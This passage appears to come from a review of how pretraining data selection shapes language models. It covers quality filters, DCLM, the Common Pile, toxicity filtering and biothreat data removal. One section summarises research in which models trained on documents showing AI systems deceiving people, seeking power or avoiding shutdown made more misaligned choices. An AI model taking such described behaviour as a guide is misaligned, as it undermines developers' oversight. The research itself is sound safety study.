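Quality filters also change proportions unintentionally. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the CLIP filter reduced the preference for "Male" from 81% to 64%, while their own classifier raised it to 86%. The CLIP filter therefore reduced one kind of gender bias even though it greatly lowered location accuracy, and a single fairness score would have hidden one of these effects.

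Adding languages to the training data doesn't help a model learn facts that speakers everywhere leave out of captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that a model trained on captions translated from many languages did worse than one trained on LAION's English captions at the kinds of reasoning that captions rarely spell out.

### Attempts to filter without losing coverage

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, replaced both usual filters with a limit on common subjects. They listed concepts in more than 300 languages from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database, and counted how many captions mention each one. A caption's chance of staying in the data depends on how common its concepts are:

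$$P(\text{keep}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{t_{\text{lang}}}{\text{number of matches}}\right)$$

The English MetaCLIP data used a threshold $t$ of 170,000. A concept with 1.7 million matches keeps about a tenth of them, and one with 50,000 keeps them all. In a small language, few concepts would reach that threshold, so the common ones would dominate the data. Chuang and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language, so that rare concepts provide the same share of matches in every language, about 6%.

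With this method, adding other languages still lowered English accuracy in a model the size of the largest original CLIP, but in a bigger model it raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. Chuang and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the added data, so the new languages didn't displace English examples. Pouget and colleagues had kept training length fixed, which probably accounts for part of the trade-off they found. Avoiding that trade-off takes more computation and a bigger model.

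A high count of concepts or countries doesn't guarantee varied images. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined the English part of the cleaned LAION dataset and two others. Among captions that could be tied to a place, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48%, African countries for 3.8% and South American ones for 1.8%. Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the relationship was moderate, so a developer could collect a million more pictures of Kenya and find that most of them show safaris.

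*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) keeps the scoring filter but tries to limit the damage it does. A model helps choose its own training data. This tends to favour pairs that confirm what the model has already learned, so the method mixes in other data. Its developers also suggest filtering some groups' images less strictly than others', which would require knowing which group each image belongs to.

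*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) first selects images from a chosen region and then applies a quality threshold only to those, so they aren't compared with images from the whole web. It also translates English data into the region's languages, which gives a model more text in those languages but doesn't change the images.

Some developers may do better by filtering less. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) scored 89 million question-and-answer exchanges about images for quality and found that keeping a broad range gave better results than strict filtering. The data came from more than 200 existing datasets, which are much cleaner than raw web pages, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

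## DCLM and the Common Pile: general models built from selected text

Developers have built capable general models from carefully selected text. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project, kept less than 2% of a huge web archive, and models trained on that text were better than models trained on more loosely filtered text. The Common Pile (2025) contains only text that is out of copyright or that its owners let anyone reuse. Models trained on it performed about as well as others of the same size and training length. But both datasets leave out a lot of text, and a developer with a very large computing budget soon has to repeat selected text many times.

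### How DCLM chose its text

Datasets are hard to compare when each is used to train a different model, so *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed everything except the data. Anyone could propose a way to select text from a pool containing all of Common Crawl before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They could then train a model of a set size with a set recipe and score it on 53 tests.

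For their own selection, Li's team began with RefinedWeb's filtering rules, which drop pages that are not in English, are repetitive or look like spam. They also block web addresses containing strings from the bad-word list that C4's makers had applied to whole pages. The team then removed near-duplicates, scored the remaining documents with a classifier and kept the top-scoring tenth. This left 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the pool.

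The classifier was fastText, a small program that scores a document using its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The team trained it on about 200,000 examples of good text and the same number of ordinary web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written partly by OpenAI's models, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier therefore gives higher scores to text that reads like a clear answer to a question.

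The choice of examples mattered a lot. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens. The core score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Examples of good text | Documents kept | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
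| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

RefinedWeb, which used no such classifier, scored 36.9 in a separate comparison at this scale, so selecting text that resembles Wikipedia may not have helped. More elaborate methods, such as asking a language model whether a page was useful, did worse than fastText. Human judgements of quality also helped little in finding good training text.

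In a later comparison with the same model size and amount of training, C4 gave a core score of 37.1, RefinedWeb 39.7 and DCLM's selection between 44 and 45. On MMLU, the models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb scored close to chance, while the DCLM model reached 38% in one of the paper's tables and 42% in another. With twice as much training, the DCLM model roughly matched the core score of Llama 2, a Meta model of the same size, and beat it on MMLU, using a seventh of the computation. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain, because the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, when the team removed text that overlapped with the test's questions.

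### What the tests leave out

A filter that favours clear answers suits a benchmark with many exam-style questions. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* suggests that the quality such classifiers detect is close to similarity of style or subject. DCLM is good evidence that selecting data improves a model on the tests its developers use, but the team also used those tests to choose the classifier.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker at code and mathematics, and that fairness, other languages and safety need further work. A good average score on their tests, like a low average loss, can hide poor results on a dialect or a rare subject.

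The team ran a few checks on bias and toxicity. With prompts that tend to elicit abuse, the DCLM model produced toxic text 7% of the time, compared with 9% for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. But it was the worst of the four at recognising toxic comments, getting 53% right against Llama 3's 74%. The models differ in too many other ways for these figures to show what the filter did.

### Why the best filter depends on the computing budget

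DCLM's rules give strict filters an advantage. At each model size, the pool held about 57 times as many tokens as were needed for training, so a filter could discard 98% of it and training would still repeat almost nothing. A company training on 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, would need more than eight passes over DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured how much such repetition hurts CLIP-type image models. From a pool of 128 million captioned images, they kept the tenth that passed a filter like LAION's. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered data had an average score 7.5 points higher than the model trained on the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million examples, when the first model had seen each filtered pair some 35 times, training on the whole pool gave better results.

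The best threshold also loosened as training got longer, from keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs in the shortest runs to keeping the top 40% in the longest. Goyal and colleagues conclude that developers need to know how long they will train before they choose a filter. They caution that the crossover could come later in larger pools.

Repeated text also loses value. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and found that up to four passes over the same text cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula for the value of repeated text:

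$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ the number of repeats after the first pass, and $D'$ the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant $R^{*}$, estimated from the experiments, is about 15.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens, selects the best 1 trillion and can afford to train on 15 trillion. The model reads the selected text 15 times, so $R$ is 14:

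$$D' = 1 + 15\left(1-e^{-14/15}\right) \approx 10.1 \text{ trillion}$$

The first pass is worth 1 trillion fresh tokens, and the fifteenth adds only about 0.4 trillion. If the developer keeps the whole pool, the model reads it one and a half times, which is worth 14.9 trillion fresh tokens. The table shows the same calculation for other budgets, in trillions of tokens.

| Training budget | Keep the best 1 trillion | Keep the best 3 trillion | Keep all 10 trillion |
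|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 14.9 |
| 60 | 15.7 | 35.3 | 52.5 |

With a training budget of 1 trillion tokens, selection has no downside, so any gain in quality helps. At 15 trillion, strict selection helps only if a selected token is worth about 1.5 ordinary ones, and at 60 trillion, more than three. Keeping 3 trillion tokens avoids most of the loss at 15 trillion. These figures are only a rough guide because they treat quality as a simple multiplier. Goyal and colleagues argue that no single count of effective tokens can describe a mixture of good and poor data.

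Newer experiments suggest that repeating text many times is worth even less. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text and found that the average value of a repeated token falls to half that of a fresh one after about $2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$ passes, where $D/N$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters in the example above, that is about nine passes. After 15 passes, the whole run would be worth less than 8 trillion fresh tokens, not 10.1 trillion.

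That formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters, so applying it to one with 100 billion is speculative. But Chai and Xiong also found that repetition can do harm, which the older formula rules out. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text would have given.

### Filtering at the largest budgets

Training on repeated data will probably become more common. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the web grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially.

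Filtering still helps at moderate budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that this advantage eventually disappears. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the full sample if they trained for long enough, even though the researchers measured loss on clean English text and only 28% of the sample passed the English filter.

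DCLM's own filter left only about 14 million tokens in this experiment, which a large model soon exhausts. The team therefore tried pools of up to 10 billion tokens, comparing unfiltered text with text selected by RefinedWeb's filter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass over the smallest pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten passes over the largest.

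From these results, Mohri and colleagues project that training on DCLM's whole pool would beat training on RefinedWeb's selection at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training run so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The projection also extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested. It therefore gives developers little reason to stop filtering now, but it suggests that they should filter less strictly as their computing budgets grow.

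The team also deliberately added junk to the training data. Documents made of random strings did little harm to larger models, and extra documents with shuffled words improved them, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Convincing false statements are more dangerous, since a model trained on enough repetitions of the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it.

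The safety reasons for filtering still apply, since a model that can learn useful information from scrambled web pages can probably also learn from a few dangerous documents.

### The Common Pile: selection by licence

Copyright restricts what text a developer can use, regardless of quality. Most legal systems protect most of the text on the web. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) reported that some countries had exemptions for text and data mining, but that many rights holders objected to unpaid use and had brought numerous lawsuits, with possible damages in the billions of dollars. More websites had also started to block AI crawlers.

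Kandpal's team avoided most of this dispute by collecting 7.6 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. An open licence lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, so the team excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. Writers who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind.

The team could not rely on stated licences, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, a practice known as licence laundering. The team left out several collections for this reason, including a large set of YouTube transcripts, and instead chose more than 2,000 channels by hand. For web pages, a program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Many of these notices covered only a picture on the page, so people checked the 1,000 largest sites and kept 537. The team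 also avoided text written by language models, because it was unclear who could license it. Some mistakes probably remain, and the program missed sites that show their licence only as an image.

The team then removed non-English text, duplicates, badly scanned pages and text that classifiers scored as toxic. This left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. To choose the training mix, they trained a small model on each of the larger sources and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. They used only a quarter of the patents, the largest source after filtering, and repeated many of the others six times. The resulting mix of 1 trillion tokens had roughly these proportions:

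| Kind of text | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 34% |
| Computer code and programmers' discussions | 20% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 13% |
| Wikipedia and other wikis | 10% |
| Web pages, including news | 9% |
| Government and legal documents, including patents | 9% |
| Books and teaching materials | 5% |
| Other | 1% |

### How the Comma models scored

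The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on this mix, one for a single pass through the data and the other for about two. The table compares them with models of the same size and training length that other developers trained on unlicensed text. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Nine language tests | Two coding tests |
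|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 | 30.8 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 | 30.3 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 23.9 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 56.4 | 13.5 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 27.3 |
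| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 | 58.0 | 22.9 |

Comma's narrow lead at 1 trillion tokens comes entirely from code. On the language tests, it was about a point behind four of the five other models. It did better than Llama 1 on the exam questions in MMLU (42.4% against 34.8%) but much worse on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue (62.6% against 76.2%). It was also behind on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical tasks.

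A more controlled comparison showed the same weakness. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Comma mix averaged 40.8, while three earlier openly licensed collections averaged between 36.2 and 37.6. FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7. Its biggest advantage over the Comma mix was on HellaSwag, with 48.2 against 39.9, while the Comma mix was slightly ahead on MMLU.

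These are good results for such restricted data, but the competing models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same 11 tests. There is not currently enough openly licensed text for a run of that length. By Muennighoff's formula, even repeating 460 billion tokens endlessly would help no more than training on about 7.4 trillion fresh ones.

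### Subjects and voices that open licences leave out

Kandpal and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport. People who write about their gardens or football teams seldom attach a licence, so their pages are left out of the Common Pile even when they would be happy to share them.

Work by professional writers is mostly missing too, because they usually keep their copyright. News makes up only about 0.04% of the training tokens, even after six repeats, and comes from 20 outlets such as Global Voices and Meduza. Most of the older books are American works published before 1929 or other titles in the public domain, so modern novels and memoirs are scarce. The older books probably underrepresent women and minorities and carry the prejudices of their time.

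Academic coverage is uneven as well. The largest collection of papers includes about 2.4 million on medicine but only 37,000 on history and 28,000 on philosophy. Another 1.5 million are on biology, so selecting by licence does little to keep potentially dangerous scientific knowledge out of a model.

The team kept mainly English text, so other languages are almost absent. Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection of similar size, covers more languages but has much less English.

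The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Transcribed speech could add some of the missing everyday language. The team transcribed more than 470,000 hours of YouTube lectures, reviews, vlogs and other videos, but the transcripts make up only about 0.5% of the training mix.

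## Toxic text: models that must recognise abuse without producing it

A newspaper might use the same language model to screen readers' comments for abuse and to draft polite replies. The model has to recognise slurs, threats and veiled insults in the comments without writing any in its replies. Its performance on both tasks depends on how much toxic text the developer left in the pretraining data. Text usually counts as "toxic" if a classifier scores it as insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful.

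Removing toxic text from the pretraining data makes a freshly pretrained model write less abuse, but also makes it somewhat worse at recognising it. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether removal still helps after post-training. In two of them, adding examples of good behaviour helped more than removing bad ones.

### Toxicity filters and quality filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the data at a time. They used the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and medical papers, and C4 without its banned-word list. To filter out toxic text, they scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API and removed everything above one of five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

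To test recognition, the team fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of abuse and measured how well it separated toxic texts from harmless ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. To test generation, they had each model continue the openings of passages, 25 times each. In the table of results for C4, the recognition column averages four published scores, and the generation column gives the percentage of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation.

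| Documents removed | Share kept | Recognition | Toxic continuations | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | 90.1 | 49.6 | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 41.8 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 88.3 | 41.9 | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 88.1 | 40.3 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 87.5 | 34.8 | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 87.3 | 30.0 | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 84.3 | 19.8 | −2.7% |

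The strictest filter more than halved the toxic continuations and lowered recognition by 4.6 points. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a set of examples designed to be hard for classifiers. The score on DynaHate's last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, fell by less than a point. The filter therefore reduced recognition most on difficult cases, where moderators most need help.

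The smaller differences are less certain, because the team trained each model only once. The unfiltered C4 model scored 91.2 on one recognition test in one set of results and 93.1 in another. But the pattern also appeared with the Pile, where the strictest filter lowered recognition by 2.7% and toxic generation by 31%. The generation figures may overstate the filters' benefit, since the team used Perspective API both to choose which documents to remove and to score the output. A filtered model could still write kinds of abuse that Perspective API misses.

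Longpre and colleagues say question answering may have suffered simply because the toxicity filters left less data. Data loss cannot be the whole explanation, because a quality filter they tested removed 54% of C4, more than any of the toxicity filters, and question answering improved by 0.7%. Toxicity filters probably also remove useful writing. Books had the most profane and sexual content of any source in the Pile, but also scored high for quality. Leaving them out lowered toxic generation by 6.2%, toxicity recognition by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%.

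The quality filter, which Google had used for its PaLM models, keeps text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. It made models more capable but also more likely to generate toxic text. The mildest version removed 9% of documents, improved question answering by 2.5% and raised toxic generation by 7.3%. The strictest version improved recognition of toxic text by 1.8% and raised toxic generation by 9.6%. Removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%, and Longpre and colleagues could not explain why.

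They advise anyone building a model for moderation to use the inverse filter, which gave the best recognition scores. For general models, they suggest favouring recognition during pretraining and reducing abusive output afterwards. They did not test how well that second step would work.

### Adding 4chan posts to make toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on abusive text. They expected the models to develop a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later corrections could target more precisely.

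A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j\rvert$$

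Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of concept $i$. The result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

Suppose a model has to fit three concepts, one of them toxicity, into two dimensions. If it spreads them evenly, any two lines meet at 60 degrees and each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If it places the other two concepts only 20 degrees apart, toxicity can sit at 80 degrees to both. Toxicity's entanglement falls to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94. Pushing the model away from toxicity now shifts it along each of the other concepts by 17% of the push instead of 50%, so the correction has smaller side effects.

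Li and colleagues first trained a tiny model with a four-dimensional internal space on 12 artificial patterns. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and they became less entangled as the team added examples. The team then trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for racist and obscene content. They raised the proportion of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained each version twice. Every version had the same amount of C4 text, so a loss of clean data could not explain the results.

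The researchers used probes to test whether training on 4chan data made the model represent toxicity more clearly. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic text from harmless text using only the signals in one part of the model. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained only on C4. This difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more parts where probes were very accurate. Those parts matter for activation steering because the researchers adjusted the signals in only 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words.

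The next table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, using prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a correction damages the model's general ability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

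| Correction | 4chan posts | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

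The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before correction, but less toxic after both received the same correction. The DPO result is probably the most useful to developers, since many already use this kind of training and the loss hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained much less from the 4chan posts, with toxicity on ToxiGen falling only from 39.3 to 37.6.

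The steering results are less impressive when comparing models with similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Strong steering also raised its loss by 0.61, about twice the increase for the C4 model. Lower entanglement should have reduced such side effects, though the same steering setting may push one model harder than the other.

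With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below that of the C4 model. Li and colleagues tested one model size and one source of toxic text, and mostly used steering to reduce toxicity. Real toxicity filters also remove novels, memoirs and court reports, which may affect a model differently from forum posts. If a model trained on toxic text is released with open weights, anyone who runs it can switch off the steering and get a model more abusive than one trained on clean text.

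### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful page without keeping its wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (harmless) to 5. They had a language model rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the context and the dangers. They used pages scoring 4 or 5 to make dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why, and then turned those dialogues into articles on moral questions.

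One rewritten page was originally a listing for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and connects it to racism. The published extract leaves out the town and the year, so rewriting can remove facts as well as offensive wording. But rewriting also makes a classifier's mistakes less damaging, because a harmless page flagged in error is rewritten instead of deleted.

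The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After post-training that included safety examples, they all refused nearly every harmful request. The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
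|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and filtered output | 8.4% |

For the last row, the team inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful pages. When the trained model writes, a program looks at several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning worked much less well, leaving compliance at about 30%.

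Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. Their evidence is the five-point rise when they kept only harmless pages, but a difference of that size could be chance variation between training runs. The later improvements are larger, but they come from added text that teaches the behaviour the test measures. Refusal dialogues would probably help a model refuse requests whether or not it had seen harmful pages.

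The drawbacks are also unclear. Maini and colleagues warn that a model trained only on harmless pages could lose a lot of factual knowledge, yet theirs averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. They write in the introduction that the safer models were modestly less helpful because they refused too often, but in the results section they report no such loss on 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

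*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports the main finding. The team trained models on harmless text and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and other additions from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. The model that never received them was the least safe straight after pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models at that stage, while the output filter worked best when the additions began at the start. Earlier additions also helped probes separate safe from harmful text, much as 4chan posts had in Li and colleagues' models.

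Rewriting can clean up even very abusive sources, though it may not produce a better model. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, which brought their toxicity scores below those of ordinary conversations written by the same model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared rewriting with deletion in very small models, where 3.39% of the training sentences were toxic. Rewriting those sentences barely reduced the models' social bias, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxic text in particular.

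Rewriting may also leave the newspaper's moderation problem unsolved. Maini and colleagues tested whether models complied with harmful requests, but not whether they could recognise abuse. A model that has read many explanations of why racism is wrong may still miss a coded insult if it has rarely seen one. Labelling keeps the original wording. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Llama 3 already take this approach, detecting toxic text without removing it and using that information later in training.

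### Text about how AI systems behave

Training data also contain many descriptions of AI systems, including stories about AI villains and research papers about models that deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems they read about. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

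One model was trained on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the main training data. Two others were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, papers and stories. In one set of documents, AI systems facing important decisions acted as their developers would want. In the other, they deceived people, sought power or avoided being shut down.

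Each test question described a similar situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what the developers would want). Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. The artificial documents covered the situations in the article questions, but none were written for the textbook questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results for article questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

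| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more, including on the textbook questions. On the article questions, the first and third models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference between them is weak evidence about whether bad examples make a model worse. Stronger evidence comes from models that received the misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining. They made the misaligned choice 67% to 74% of the time.

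After post-training, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model (21% against 34%), a surprise similar to Li and colleagues' result. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later. But models trained on such examples only near the end of pretraining still chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time, so any benefit depends on when the examples appear.

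Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the team added them. Adding them throughout training lowered scores on two reasoning tests by 11 points each. Stories about kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the team had the resources for only one training run per dataset.

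### Why the results conflict

Tice and colleagues say their findings agree with those of Li's and Maini's teams. The findings do agree that a model can benefit from training on text about bad behaviour, at least when the text shows someone rejecting that behaviour. But they conflict on the effect of removal alone. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained without most text about AI made misaligned choices six points less often, while Maini and colleagues' model trained only on harmless pages complied with harmful requests five points more often.

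The teams probably disagree partly because they measured different things. A model can write insults by imitating a style, without understanding much about abuse. To refuse a harmful request, it has to recognise that the request is harmful, and examples of harm in its training data may help. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering works better on facts than on behaviour because a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge.

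The results also depend on when researchers test the model. Longpre's and Li's teams both found that models trained on less toxic data produced less toxic output before any correction. Li and colleagues found that more toxic data led to less toxic output only after steering, prompting or post-training. A developer releasing a model without further training therefore has more reason to filter out toxic text than one who will post-train the model and keep it on its own servers. But the timing of the tests does not explain why Sam and colleagues found that the model trained only on harmless text was the least safe even before post-training.

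None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues did not use the reinforcement learning now common at leading companies. More extensive post-training might remove most of the differences that came from the pretraining data. But Tice and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining becomes harder to change as models and datasets grow. If so, the choice of data would matter more for the largest models.

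## Removing knowledge of biological threats: language models and protein models

General-purpose models learn facts about viruses and laboratory methods from the web, and some of those facts could help a person make a biological weapon. Developers usually deal with this after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data as a promising alternative, because it is hard to make a model forget something. OpenAI gave the same reason for filtering DALL-E 2's training data.

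Two studies left data related to biological threats out of training and then tried to put the knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered web text for language models, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) filtered the data for protein models. In both studies, filtering removed much of the target knowledge and left almost everything else intact. In the language models, it also held up longer than safeguards added after pretraining. But by Maiwald and colleagues' estimates, someone who already had suitable data could undo either filter for less than $100 of computing.

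### How the two-stage filter worked

O'Brien's team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford. They began with 24,453 scientific papers that other researchers had gathered as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The papers cover subjects close to biological weapons but are fairly harmless, so researchers can experiment with them openly.

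The first stage was a blocklist with 6,178 entries. A language model picked technical terms out of about 15,000 of the papers, and the team kept those that were much less common in general biology papers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, so about 92% of web documents passed after a simple text search.

In the second stage, a classifier screened the remaining documents. Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers, so a classifier trained only on those might have missed the same facts in a news story. To add more varied examples, the team used language models to rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and to label about 75,000 web pages.

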